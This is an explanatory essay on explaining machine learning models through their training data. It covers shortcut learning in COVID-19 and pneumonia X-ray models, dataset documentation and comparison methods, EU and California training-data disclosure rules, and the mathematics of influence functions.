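# Explaining machine learning models by showing people their training data

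## Explaining a model by where it came from

A machine learning model is a computer program that learns its behaviour from examples rather than from rules written by people. To build one that detects lung disease, developers collect X-rays and their diagnoses, and an automatic procedure adjusts the program until its answers fit the diagnoses well. Much of what the finished model does therefore comes from the examples and the events that produced them. One way to explain a model is to trace its behaviour to these causes by showing people the dataset, the examples behind a single prediction, or the features that those examples share. Philosophers call an explanation etiological when it explains a thing by what produced it.

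A case from the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic shows what such an explanation can add. Several groups had reported models that detected the disease in chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, built models the same way and examined them with saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that contribute most to a model's answer. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also frequently highlighted the laterality marker, a tag at the edge of the image that identifies the patient's left or right side. To check the maps, the researchers swapped markers between images. The marker style more common among COVID-19 patients raised the predicted odds of disease, and the other style lowered them. Swapping random patches of the same size had significantly less effect.

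The models used the tag, which predicted COVID-19 because of how people had assembled the data. The 408 images of COVID-19 patients came from an online collection of figures from scientific publications and other websites. The 112,120 images of patients without COVID-19 came from one American hospital, the Clinical Center of the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Anything that differed between the two sources, including the style of the marker, therefore also distinguished patients with COVID-19 from those without it. On X-rays from a region of Spain, the models lost half of their predictive performance.

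### How a tag becomes evidence of disease

Each X-ray and its diagnosis form a training example, and the diagnosis is the label, which the model learns to predict. A feature is any property of the example that the model can use, such as a white patch in the lung, the position of the shoulders or the shape of the marker. The model is a long formula whose adjustable numbers are called parameters. DeGrave and colleagues used a standard image network, DenseNet-121. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used the same design in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* and counted 6,963,081 parameters.

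During training the model looks at an example and produces a probability *p* that the disease is present. A loss function then turns the error into a number. Both teams used cross-entropy, which is −ln *p* when the patient has the disease and −ln(1 − *p*) when the patient does not. Giving a sick patient a probability of 0.9 costs about 0.11, while giving the same patient 0.1 costs about 2.30. Next comes the gradient, which states for every parameter how fast the loss would rise if that parameter grew slightly. The procedure moves each parameter a small step in the opposite direction:

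new parameter = old parameter − step size × gradient

Both teams started with a step size of 0.01 and repeated the update over many small batches of examples.

We can follow one feature through this arithmetic in a much simpler model. Suppose the model multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and uses the logistic function to convert the sum into a probability *p* that the patient is sick. Let *w* be the weight on a marker of the COVID-19 style, let *x* be 1 if the marker is in the image and 0 otherwise, and let *y* be 1 for a sick patient and 0 for a healthy one. The gradient for *w* is then (*p* − *y*) × *x*. If a sick patient's X-ray has the marker and *p* is 0.1, the gradient is −0.9 and the update adds 0.009 to *w*. A healthy patient's X-ray without the marker does not change *w*. Only a healthy patient's X-ray with the marker would lower *w*, and a dataset that takes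 its sick and healthy patients from different places may contain hardly any. A real network has no single weight for the marker, but the same kind of update builds a detector for it out of many parameters.

Each training update uses only the pixels, the label and the current parameters, none of which records whether a bright shape is fluid in a lung or a piece of metal. A feature is spurious if it predicts the label in the dataset only because of how people collected or made the data, and the training procedure never receives that information. A saliency map doesn't contain it either. *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays* (2024) reports maps that highlighted clinically relevant parts of the lungs, along with heart-monitor wiring, breathing tubes and annotations. The researchers could say only that the wiring and annotations "possibly" represented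 a shortcut.

### From the hospital ward to the prediction

A prediction is the last in a series of steps. People fall ill and doctors order X-rays. Someone collects part of what the hospital recorded, then selects images and labels them to make a dataset. Training fits the model's parameters to the dataset, and the fitted model makes a prediction for a new patient. The pneumonia study by Zech and colleagues is useful because it lets us examine nearly every step. It covers 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems: the NIH Clinical Center, Mount Sinai in New York and a network in Indiana.

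A network trained to detect pneumonia in chest images from Mount Sinai and the NIH had an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.931 on new images from the same two hospital systems. The AUC is the chance that the model ranks a random patient with pneumonia above a random patient without it, so guessing scores 0.5. On images from Indiana, the same network scored 0.815. It scored 0.805 on Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on NIH images alone, both lower than its score on the two mixed together. This is odd, because mixing the patients doesn't make any individual image easier to read.

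The dataset explains the oddity. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of the images were labeled pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at the NIH, so in a mixed group, knowing the hospital helps a great deal in predicting the label. Ranking patients by hospital system alone scored 0.861.

Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to identify which hospital system an image came from, and it was right for 99.95% of the NIH images and 99.98% of Mount Sinai's. Its heatmaps highlighted the metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture. This does not show that the pneumonia network used the token, because the heatmaps came from the hospital network. The hospital network also did not need the token. On average, about 36 of the 49 regions of an NIH image were each enough to identify the source with at least 95% certainty, so cropping out the corner would have changed little.

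The best evidence that the difference in disease rates caused the reliance on the hospital comes from an experiment that varied that difference. The researchers drew five groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital system, and trained a network on each group. Every group had an overall pneumonia rate of 5%, and only the split of cases between the two systems changed. When both systems had a rate of 5%, the network scored 0.739 on new patients from those systems and 0.732 on patients in Indiana. When Mount Sinai had a rate of 9.9% and the NIH 0.1%, the first score rose to 0.899 and the second fell to 0.641.

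The imbalance had its own causes. Most of Mount Sinai's images were portable scans, which staff take at the bedside of patients too unstable to go to the radiology department, while all of Indiana's patients were outpatients. The labels also differed. Software extracted them from radiologists' reports, and the version for Mount Sinai counted a case as positive when the radiologist explicitly raised pneumonia as a possibility. Zech and colleagues think either sicker patients or looser labels could produce a large gap, but they lacked the patient details to determine how much each contributed.

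Using data from only one hospital does not always avoid this problem. Within Mount Sinai, pneumonia was more common among portable scans from the inpatient wards than among those from the emergency department (41.1% against 32.8%), and a network separated the two departments' scans without error. The researchers found out why this was easy only when they looked through the images by hand. The departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the archive stored the emergency department's images with their colours inverted.

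### Looking back and looking within

The distinction between explaining a thing by its history and explaining it by its parts is older than this research. The philosopher Wesley Salmon drew it in 1984. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, the etiological aspect of an explanation traces an event's causal history, and the constitutive aspect concerns "the internal causal mechanisms that account for" the event's nature. A constitutive explanation therefore explains a thing by how it works now.

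Siegel and Craver (2023), in *Phenomenological Laws and Mechanistic Explanations*, illustrate the two kinds of explanation with the kidney, which regulates the concentration of blood plasma. One can explain this capacity by describing how the kidney develops in the embryo or how natural selection shaped it. One can also explain it by describing what the kidney's parts do now and how they fit together. Siegel and Craver regard these explanations as complementary. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science makes a similar point about memory. Explaining how children develop the capacity to recall episodes from their lives means identifying past causes, while explaining how people encode such episodes means describing working parts.

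Most technical work on explaining neural networks is about a model's working parts. *Mechanistic?* (2024) defines mechanistic interpretability, a prominent branch of this work, as research that discovers causal mechanisms linking a network's input to its output through its intermediate representations. A saliency map also concerns the finished model, but it is cruder because it marks regions of the input and leaves out the steps between input and output.

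Etiological and constitutive explanations also have to meet different standards. In another of Siegel and Craver's examples, Anna heats a balloon with a hair dryer and it pops. The gas law, which relates temperature, volume and pressure, helps to explain the pop because heating the gas made the difference. But the law cannot explain why gases expand when heated, because it only restates that they do. Explaining that requires an account of the gas's molecules. The make-up of the COVID-19 dataset plays much the same role as the hair dryer. It can explain why the model came to depend on the marker without any description of the network's layers. Explaining how those layers detect the marker from pixels requires examining the network itself.

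Siegel and Craver note that many philosophers in their tradition count something as a cause if one could change the effect by changing it. The five groups of patients in the pneumonia study pass this test, because changing the distribution of cases changed the network. In principle, a researcher can apply the same test to a single training example by removing it and retraining the model. Influence functions are formulas that estimate the result without retraining.

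*Two Types of Explainability for Machine Learning Models* (Faron Ray, 2022) draws a related distinction for machine learning. Ray argues that people who want an explainable model may want to understand causes in the features the model uses to make its predictions, or they may want to understand what in the world makes those features predictive. According to Ray, each kind of cause gives rise to its own type of explanation and explainability. In the COVID-19 case, the marker is a cause in the features. The decision to take sick patients from one source and healthy patients from another is a cause in the world, and it made the marker predictive.

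Ray's distinction differs slightly from Salmon's. A feature may predict an outcome because of a lasting fact of biology, as when an infection clouds the lung, and that fact applies to future patients as much as to those in the dataset. So causes in the world include more than the history of one model. Ray's wording does make clear that even a complete list of the features a model uses does not explain why those features work.

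### Two questions about origin

Explaining where a model's behaviour came from can mean explaining what the model took from the data or how the data came to be as they are. Researchers can investigate what the model took from the data if they have the dataset, the model and enough computing power, as Zech and colleagues did when they varied the disease rates. To learn how the data came to be that way, they need to consult hospital records, the labelling software and people who know the wards. For example, even a perfect list of the training examples behind a prediction would not show that hospitals use portable scanners for the sickest patients.

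*Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning* (2023) describes a COVID-19 detector that, according to a heatmap, relied heavily on a letter "R" in the corner of an X-ray image, the usual sign for the patient's right side. The researchers suggested several reasons why the letter might be associated with the disease. Newer X-ray machines might print it more often. A region with many infections might happen to use machines that add it automatically. Patients with COVID-19 often lie face down to help their breathing, and in that position it is more practical to put the letter on the X-ray detector plate than on the patient. Neither the heatmap nor the image shows which of these reasons led the model to rely on the letter.

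If regional equipment causes the association, it should vanish in another region and a test there would expose the problem, but if the cause is the way nurses position patients, the association may appear in hospitals everywhere. Zech's blog post *What are radiological deep learning models actually learning?* raises this worry about portable scans. In heatmaps from a network trained only on NIH images, the printed word PORTABLE counted as evidence for an enlarged heart and for pneumonia. Doctors in most places order portable scans for patients who cannot leave their beds, so a model that exploits the word could do well at a new hospital and still contribute nothing, because the doctor who ordered the scan already knows how sick the patient is. DeGrave and colleagues likewise warn that testing a model on outside data can miss such shortcuts. In these cases, knowing how the data arose may be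 the only way to spot the problem.

How far back one should trace a model's origins depends on what one wants to know. Kasirzadeh (2024) argues in *Beyond Model Interpretability* that some outputs call for "socio-structural explanations" because machine learning models are not autonomous mathematical entities. Asking why sicker patients end up at one hospital would soon require an explanation of this kind.

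### Saphra's case against studying only the finished model

Naomi Saphra, who studies how language models change during training, thinks her field neglects this history. Her essay *Interpretability Creationism* (The Gradient, 2023) uses the title phrase for methods that look only at a model's final state. She compares them to biology before Darwin, when people explained animal traits with just-so stories, which are plausible accounts of a trait's purpose with no evidence about how the trait arose. For example, Europeans once believed that a small bird feeding a cuckoo chick was honoured to have the guest. Saphra argues that researchers risk telling similar stories about structures inside a neural network, because a structure may be a leftover from early training, like the human tailbone, or a side effect with no function.

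One of her examples, from Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* (2025), concerns networks that classify images. Some of their neurons respond strongly to a single class, such as cats. Performance improved when researchers prevented such neurons from forming during training, although the neurons' strong responses would suggest that the network needs them.

Saphra's most developed case, in *The Parable of the Prinia's Egg*, is about grammar in language models that learn by filling in hidden words. Attention heads, which are components of these models, come to specialise in grammatical relations, such as that between a verb and its object. Earlier researchers had found that removing the specialised heads from a finished model did more damage than removing others. Saphra doubts that this shows the model uses them for grammar, since the rest of the network may have become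 entangled with heads that no longer serve any function. She and her colleagues compared 25 independently trained models and found no significant correlation between the strength of the specialisation and grammatical ability. But when they followed models through training, the specialisation appeared abruptly after about 20,000 steps, and grammatical ability jumped soon afterwards. Suppressing the specialisation during training left grammatical ability persistently poor, and promoting it made the ability arrive earlier.

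This is good evidence, and the history restored a claim that comparing finished models had put in doubt. Saphra also limits her thesis. She grants that some claims need no observation of training, such as the claim that a certain neuron activates when a certain property is present, or that some kind of information remains accessible inside the model. Observing training is also not enough for causal claims, which require interventions.

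The history in her argument is mostly that of the parameters. Researchers study it through checkpoints, copies of the model saved during training, but checkpoints alone do not show how particular training examples changed the parameters. Her argument supports explanation by training data indirectly, by giving a reason to ask how a structure arose. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) connects the parameters' history more closely to the training data. It calls for work on how mechanisms develop through training, and aims to derive the working assumptions of mechanistic interpretability from training dynamics and the statistics of the data.

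### Whether the present parameters are enough

One objection to explaining a model by where it came from is that a model's output depends only on its input and its parameters. Two models with identical parameters will behave identically, even if one learned them from hospital records and someone typed in the other's by hand. According to this objection, once we know the parameters, the model's history adds nothing to the explanation.

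The premise is correct, and it guarantees that an explanation without history always exists. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) calls this the straightforward explanation. It is a trace of every step of the computation, which amounts to a formal proof that this network gives this output for this input. The paper adds that such traces are typically neither concise nor illuminating, and for the pneumonia network a trace would include arithmetic on nearly seven million parameters. But this does not yet justify explaining a model by its history, because someone who prefers to explain it by its present workings can answer that a long trace needs a better summary.

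The objection fails for a different reason. People want to know whether a model's outputs will be right, as well as what they will be. The pneumonia network scored 0.931 on patients from its home hospitals and 0.815 in Indiana with the same parameters. Those parameters determine its answer for any image, but whether the answer is right also depends on how the features it uses relate to disease where the image was taken. Inspecting the parameters cannot reveal that relationship, but the history of the data can at least give grounds for expecting it to hold or not. If a marker predicted disease because two collections happened to differ, there is no reason to expect it to predict disease elsewhere.

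A model's history can also help people decide what to change. Yao (2021), in *Explanatory Pluralism in Explainable AI*, observes that one can explain why a model classifies an image as it does by citing the relevant features or the distribution of labels in the dataset, and that the two answers suggest different interventions. The first helps someone who wants a different output for similar images, while the second helps someone who wants to change the model's behavior by training it on different data. Training on different data may not fix the problem, however. DeGrave and colleagues also trained models on sick and healthy patients from a single Spanish region, a far better matched dataset, and these models too did well on held-out images but poorly on images from outside the dataset.

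The objection is still right that a dataset does not determine the model trained on it, which limits what the data can explain. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, point out that two networks can perform equally well on the training set but compute their answers in essentially different ways, and therefore generalise differently. Saphra also stresses that small random events early in training can send a model in a direction from which it does not recover. Every model trained on a dataset with a telltale marker has the opportunity to use it, but some may use it much more than others. To find out whether their own models used the markers, DeGrave and colleagues had to swap them and observe the change in predictions.

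## Describing and searching the whole dataset

The simplest way to show people what a model was trained on is to describe the dataset as a whole, without linking any item to a prediction. In the COVID-19 case, even a short description would have been a useful warning that the sick and healthy patients came from different sources. People can write the description before training any model, and it applies to every model later trained on the data.

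### What goes into a description

In *Datasheets for Datasets*, Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018) proposed a standard form for describing datasets. In electronics, every component comes with a datasheet that lists its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses, and they argued that every dataset should come with one too. Their datasheet is a list of questions for the dataset's creators about its motivation, composition, collection, processing and labelling, uses, distribution and maintenance.

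Under composition, the creators state what each item represents, how many items there are, and which groups of people appear and in what numbers. If the dataset is a sample, they explain what it is a sample of, whether it is representative and how they checked. They also list known errors and missing information. Under collection, they explain whether they observed the data directly, had people report it or inferred it from something else, as when they use a model to estimate a person's age. They also state when the data was collected, with what tools, who collected it and what those people were paid. They describe any cleaning and labelling, and say whether they kept the raw data.

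Answers like these would have exposed only some of the problems in the pneumonia study. A good answer about labelling would have revealed Mount Sinai's looser labels, but the creators would probably not have thought to mention the inverted colours.

A datasheet contains only what its creators know and choose to write down. Gebru and colleagues accept this limit and do not offer datasheets as proof of a dataset's composition or proof that its labels measure what they are meant to measure. They also oppose producing datasheets automatically, because they want creators to think about their choices while they can still change them. The template in *Data Cards* (2022), a later form of documentation, has a field for unsuitable uses next to the one for intended uses. Creators fill in only the problems they know of, because nobody can list every possible use of a dataset.

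### A version for people who are not specialists

Datasheets are long and written mostly for people who build models. Anik (2020), in *Data-Centric Explanations*, adapted them for people who use a model or are subject to its decisions. Anik selected the questions that seemed relevant to these readers and sorted them into five categories: collection, demographics, recommended usage, potential issues and general information. Each category opens into a list of questions with short answers. After interviews with 17 people, Anik added information about who labelled the data and removed the questions about the dataset's creators, funding and maintenance, which participants understood but did not find useful. Anik and Bunt (2021), in *Investigating Explanations that Target Training Data*, report that almost all participants in a second study found the revised version easy to understand.

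One of Anik's examples is for an imaginary system that advises judges on bail. It describes a real dataset of 11,757 criminal defendants, which the news organisation ProPublica obtained from a Florida sheriff's office. Of these defendants, 79% are men, 49.54% are African-American and 34.74% are Caucasian. Each has a score from 1 to 10 for the risk of reoffending, where 1 to 4 is low, 5 to 7 is medium and 8 to 10 is high. The potential issues listed include wrong names or dates of birth in some records, which led to matches between one person's score and another person's criminal record. A check of 400 random cases found errors in 15 of them (3.75%).

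This is a lot of information in a small space, but it has gaps. The answer about labelling gives the cut-offs for low, medium and high risk, but not who or what assigned the scores. A judge might well want to know, because a model that learns to predict these scores learns someone's assessment of risk rather than who went on to reoffend. The percentages are also hard to interpret alone. To tell whether the dataset contains too many or too few African-American defendants, the judge would need to know what percentage of everyone the county arrested was African-American. The original datasheet includes a question about whether a sample is representative, but Anik's shorter version leaves it out.

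### Counting and searching a large corpus

Creators can document a dataset by hand if it is small enough to look through. But language models are trained on corpora of hundreds of millions of web pages, and the people who assemble these corpora have read almost none of the text. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) describes tools for examining such a corpus by counting and searching.

A program can cheaply go through a whole corpus and tally a property of each document, such as its language, date or source website. For C4, a public corpus of web text, counting the documents from each website took less than six minutes on a machine with 224 processors and cost about $0.90. Counting the tokens (the words and pieces of words that a language model reads) from each website took about three and a half hours and cost $33. The second count can be worth the extra money because a website with a few very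 long documents may supply more text than one with many short documents.

Searching requires an index that lists the documents containing each word, like the index at the back of a book. Building one for a very large corpus can take a few days, and keeping it running is expensive, but anyone with access can then look up a name or a sentence. Researchers can also use the index to look for test questions in the corpus. If a model was trained on the questions and their answers, its test score will overstate its ability.

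The search finds only exact matches, so someone who searches for "heart attack" will miss a document that uses only the term "myocardial infarction". An empty result therefore does not prove that the corpus lacks the subject. Exact matching is still useful enough that OLMoTrace, a tool for tracing a language model's output to its training text, relies on it.

### Explaining how two datasets differ

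A count usually means little without something to compare it with. The most useful comparison for explaining a model is often between its training data and the data it will be used on, or between two sources that someone merged. Babbar, Guo and Rudin (2024), in *What is different between these datasets?*, developed methods for such comparisons. They argue that people need to understand a difference before they can act on it, so detecting it or comparing averages is not enough.

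One method from Babbar and colleagues labels every item with the dataset it came from and trains a network to predict that label, much as Zech and colleagues trained a network to recognise the hospital system. Babbar's network decides by comparing each item with a small set of prototypes, which are typical pieces of one dataset or the other. A person then looks at the prototypes from the two datasets side by side and describes the difference.

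They tried this on 928 recordings of people and 864 recordings of synthetic voices saying the same two sentences. Listeners found it hard to tell the two kinds apart, and the researchers did not know in advance whether they differed. The prototypes were half-second segments, and some of those from the human recordings were silent. People tend to wait a moment before they speak, whereas the synthetic voices started at once. The synthetic voices also kept a much steadier rhythm. Adding a pause of random length before the speech could be a first step toward more realistic synthetic recordings.

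Babbar and colleagues also tested the method on a difference they had created themselves. They built two partly overlapping sets of mammograms, one with more dense breast tissue than the other, as happens when one group of patients is younger. The prototypes correctly showed that density was the difference, and did so again in five repetitions with resampled patients. This was a fairly easy test, since the researchers had built in one large difference and removed the clinical markers from the images. In the COVID-19 dataset, those markers were the difference that mattered, so someone using this method to look for the causes of a model's mistakes should leave them in.

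Tables of data allow other comparisons. Babbar and colleagues selected typical loan applicants as prototypes and counted how many others resembled each one. The lower-risk group had a smaller share of people with, for example, one credit account in good standing, one payment more than 60 days late and no instalment loans. Another method examines why a feature is more important in one dataset than in the other. It looks for a group of examples whose removal would make the importance of the features as similar as possible. In census data, it picked out highly educated women with low incomes.

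That method needs a measure of importance that does not depend on one model's quirks, since two equally good models may rely on different features. Babbar and colleagues therefore average over many models. If *L*(*f*) is the loss of a model *f*, including a penalty for complexity, and *L*\* is the lowest loss that any model of the same type achieves, they consider every model for which

*L*(*f*) ≤ *L*\* + ε

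where ε is a small margin. They repeat this on resampled versions of the dataset. The result describes what the data make useful to good models in general, and a particular model may differ.

Babbar and colleagues do not have a general method for text. They suggest counting the documents in each collection that have some property a person can understand, such as formal language or a neutral tone, so someone has to think of the property first. They also warn that prototypes may miss some differences, and that researchers have no agreed way to judge whether an explanation of a whole dataset is good.

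### Tracing an item back to the raw data

Developers often change raw data before training a model on it. They merge files, delete columns, fill in missing values and convert words into numbers, and any of these steps can introduce a pattern that the model learns. A provenance record is a log of these steps that lets a person trace a training item, or a single value in it, back to the raw data.

*From XAI to XEE* (Missier, Torlone and colleagues, 2025) uses a system called PROLIT to make such records for tables. PROLIT tracks a data preparation script as it runs and stores what happens as a graph. The graph's points represent values, columns and operations, and its links show which operation used a value and which earlier value that value came from. A language model then turns the relevant part of the graph into a short account in plain language.

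Their example is a small network that predicts whether a Titanic passenger survived. They asked for a prediction about Lucile Carter, a 14-year-old girl, and used an attribution method to rank the training examples by their influence on the answer. The top-ranked example was another girl, Lillian Asplund. Her provenance record shows that the script filled in her age, which was missing from the raw data, with the median age of the passengers, then replaced the word for her sex with two columns of zeros and ones.

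The combined explanation is simple to write down. Let *I*(*x*) be the set of training examples that most influenced the prediction for *x*, and let prov(*d*) be the recorded history of a training example *d*. The explanation is then

{ prov(*d*) : *d* is in *I*(*x*) }

Missier and colleagues speculate that the influential passengers may resemble Lucile in age or sex. If they resemble her in age, the prediction about Lucile depends partly on an age for Lillian that nobody ever recorded. Someone who saw only the finished training example couldn't know this.

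Provenance records also have practical limits. Tracking every value in a large dataset produces an enormous graph, so PROLIT can record just a few items for each operation, or show only the columns involved. The records also go back only as far as the first file that the script reads. The record for Lillian shows that her age was missing, but not why, and a record of the COVID-19 dataset would go back only to the downloaded images unless someone had documented how the hospitals made them.

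### What the law requires developers to publish

All these methods require access to the data, and the developers of the best-known language models do not give it to outsiders. Outsiders depend on what the developers disclose, and the European Union and California now legally require some disclosure.

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models, such as the models behind chatbots, to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out what the summary must contain. The summary must cover every stage of training, including fine-tuning, and the amount of detail required depends on where the data came from.

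| Source of the data | What the provider must publish |
|---|---|
| Large public datasets | The name of each dataset and a link to it |
| Web pages collected by the provider | The crawlers, the dates, the types of site, and the top 10% of domain names by amount of content |
| Data licensed from rights holders | Whether the provider has such licences, and whether they cover text, images, audio or video |
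| Other private datasets | The names of those already publicly known, and a general description of the rest |
| Data from users | Whether the provider used it, and which services it came from |
| Output of other AI models | The names of the models, or a description if they are not on the market |

Providers give the overall amount of data only in broad bands. For text, the middle band runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens. Providers do not have to list individual works or give the exact proportions of their sources. The missing proportions are a serious gap when explaining a model's behaviour. For example, the share of cases at each hospital explained the pneumonia network's odd scores.

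The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and providers of older models have until 2 August 2027. The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Borak (2026), a reporter for the news service MLex, wrote that the requests went to more than 30 companies and concerned safety, security and how the companies train their models.

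The large companies were slow to comply. In late 2025, Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* found only very brief descriptions of training data from OpenAI, Google and Mistral. OpenAI now publishes summaries for its models, and *GPAI Training Transparency*, a tracker run by the AIAL research group at Trinity College Dublin, covers 80 summaries and lists 46 models that lack one. The group criticises the summaries as vague and incomplete. They are also hard to find. In *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, the group reports that it came across the pages of Google, Anthropic and Mistral more or less by accident.

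Kieran Maynard, who compiled several providers' summaries side by side, found in July 2026 that Google had answered only three of the six questions about sources. Some providers with fewer sources were more informative. The Swiss project Apertus used public datasets and ran no crawler of its own, and the company Bria trained its image model only on commercially licensed images. A reader can draw some conclusions from facts like these, but very few from knowing that a model learned from public web pages, licensed material and user conversations, since many models did.

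Since 1 January 2026, California's AB 2013 has required a public summary of the training data for systems released since the start of 2022. According to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026), the law lists 12 topics, including the sources or owners of the datasets, the number of data points, the dates of collection, any cleaning, and whether the data include personal information or copyrighted material. The law contains no penalties, so the state would probably have to enforce it through its Unfair Competition Law. The first disclosures were general. According to *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (PYMNTS, 2026), those from OpenAI and Anthropic stopped well short of giving details about particular datasets.

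Elon Musk's company xAI is challenging the law in court. In March 2026, a federal judge refused to block the law temporarily, and a federal appeals court heard xAI's appeal on 18 November. The appeals court had not published a decision by 28 November, and the duty to disclose remains in effect.

### Trade secrets, copyright and privacy

The dispute over AB 2013 is largely about trade secrets. According to Popular AI, xAI argues that even a partial account of its sources could tell rivals what data to collect. California answers that the law requires only high-level descriptions, and that xAI has not identified a specific secret it would have to reveal. The European Commission compromised in advance by designing its template to keep confidential exactly how providers select their data. xAI's and California's positions both have some force, but a company's choice of data is also one of the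 main things an outsider would need to know to explain its model.

Copyright also restricts access, because a developer generally cannot publish a corpus of other people's books and articles without their permission. The EU template requires the least disclosure for licensed data, on the grounds that the rights holders already know about the agreement. That is reasonable for the rights holders, but it does not help anyone else who wants to understand the model. Writers and artists without an agreement may also learn little, because a summary does not list individual works. The Commission recommends that providers tell people on request whether they collected material from a particular website, but providers can refuse.

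Privacy is the main obstacle with medical and legal records. The defendants in Anik's bail example did not consent to the use of their criminal records, and displaying one record to explain a decision would expose that person. Some developers create synthetic data to avoid this, but it may not represent the original data well. Babbar and colleagues compared 3,000 simulated pulse signals with 16,058 real ones from smartwatches. The simulated set had too few signals of two common types and too many of another, so someone who inspected only the simulated signals would misjudge what a model had learned from the real ones.

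### What the model used

Even with full access to a dataset, people would still not know which of its contents a model used. Descriptions, counts and comparisons can only suggest candidates, and there are usually many. A thorough comparison of the X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH would have found many differences. But once Zech and colleagues gave both hospital systems the same rate of pneumonia, these differences no longer helped to predict the label, so they did little harm.

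It therefore helps to describe how features and labels go together, as well as which features are present. Even this description doesn't establish what a model has learned, because training can produce different models from the same data. Two developers could use the 11,757 records in the bail dataset and get one model that raises its estimate of risk for men and another that ignores sex, though the description of the dataset would be the same for both.

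## Finding the training examples behind a prediction

The direct way to find out whether a training example affected a prediction is to remove it and retrain the model, which researchers call leave-one-out retraining. Ranking all the images in the COVID-19 dataset by their effect on one prediction would mean training a separate network for each of the 112,528 images.

Influence functions use a single trained model to estimate how removing a training example would change a prediction. Statisticians developed them in the 1970s and 1980s, mostly for small problems. Cook and Weisberg, for example, worked with 24 data points in 1980. Koh and Liang (2017) brought the technique to modern machine learning in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*. Many later methods of training data attribution, which score training examples by their effect on a model's behaviour, are variants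 of theirs.

### Giving one example more weight

Koh and Liang start by asking how a model's predictions would change if a particular example had not been in the training set. Removing an example is all or nothing, which makes it awkward to analyze with calculus, so they study a small change in the example's weight instead.

Ordinary training looks for the parameters θ with the lowest average loss over the *n* training examples. Each example therefore has a weight of 1/*n*. Now give one example *z* a little extra weight ε, so that training minimises

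average loss + ε × *L*(*z*, θ)

where *L*(*z*, θ) is the loss on *z*. If ε is −1/*n*, the extra term cancels the weight that *z* already had, and *z* drops out of the training set. So once we know how fast the model changes per unit of extra weight, we multiply by −1/*n* to estimate the effect of removing the example.

The next step is to work out how far the parameters move. At the lowest point of the average loss, the gradient is zero, because otherwise a small step would lower the loss further. The extra weight on *z* adds another gradient, so the parameters move until the gradient of the average loss cancels it. How far they move depends on how quickly the gradient of the average loss changes.

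The Hessian, written *H*, holds this information. It is a square table with one row and one column for every parameter, and each entry gives the rate at which the gradient for one parameter changes as another parameter moves. We can picture the average loss as a valley with the trained model at the bottom. Where the sides are steep, a short step is enough to produce a large opposing gradient. Where the floor is nearly flat, the parameters travel a long way before anything stops them. With one parameter, we would divide the new gradient by the steepness. With many, the equivalent of dividing is multiplying by the inverse of the table, *H*⁻¹:

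change in parameters per unit of extra weight = −*H*⁻¹ × (gradient of the loss on *z*)

Koh and Liang describe the inverse Hessian as a measure of the other examples' "resistance" to the change. One example can't move the parameters far in a direction that would sharply raise the loss on many others.

The last step is the chain rule. Multiplying the gradient of the loss on a test example by the change in the parameters gives the influence of *z* on the test example:

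influence = −(gradient of test loss) × *H*⁻¹ × (gradient of training loss)

Multiplying this by −1/*n* gives an estimate of how the test loss would change if *z* were removed from the training data. *z* is helpful for this prediction if removing it would raise the loss, and harmful if removing it would lower the loss. The derivation assumes that the loss has second derivatives and is bowl-shaped, with a single lowest point. Logistic regression with a suitable penalty on large weights meets both conditions, but neural networks generally don't.

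### A calculation by hand

Suppose a model learns one number θ from ten numbers and always predicts θ. Nine of the numbers average 3 and the tenth is 13. If the loss on a number *x* is half the squared error, ½(θ − *x*)², the best prediction is the mean, (27 + 13)/10 = 4.

The gradient of the loss on *x* is θ − *x*, which for the number 13 is 4 − 13 = −9. For every *x*, the gradient grows by 1 when θ grows by 1, so the Hessian is 1. Extra weight on 13 therefore moves the prediction at a rate of −1 × (−9) = 9. Multiplying this rate by −1/10 gives an estimated change in the prediction of −0.9 if we remove 13. The mean of the other nine numbers is 3, so the true change is −1.

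For a test value of 2, the gradient of the loss is 4 − 2 = 2, so the influence of 13 is −2 × 1 × (−9) = 18, and removing 13 should change the test loss by −1.8. The loss actually falls from ½(4 − 2)² = 2 to ½(3 − 2)² = 0.5, a change of −1.5. The estimate correctly shows that 13 is harmful, but it is a fifth too large.

The formula makes two errors that partly cancel. First, it uses the curvature from all ten numbers, although removing 13 also removes its share of the curvature. The other nine supply only 0.9, so the prediction falls by 0.9/0.9 = 1. Second, the formula treats the test loss as a straight line with a slope of 2, but the slope shrinks to 1 as the prediction falls from 4 to 3. Correcting only the first error would give an estimated change in loss of −2, which is further from the true change than −1.8.

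*Rescaled Influence Functions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) corrects the first error by dividing the estimated movement by 1 − *h*, where *h* is the example's share of the curvature, here 1/10. With a few parameters and a million examples, *h* is tiny and the correction hardly matters. With as many parameters as examples, a single example may account for most of the curvature in some direction, and if *h* is 0.5, the uncorrected formula predicts only half of the movement. Rubinstein and Hopkins removed between 0.1% and 5% of the training examples from five datasets of images, emails and sounds, then refitted the models. The original formula typically underestimated the effects, while the rescaled one was close in almost every case. All the models were logistic regressions, for which *h* is easy to compute.

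### When the Hessian is too large to write down

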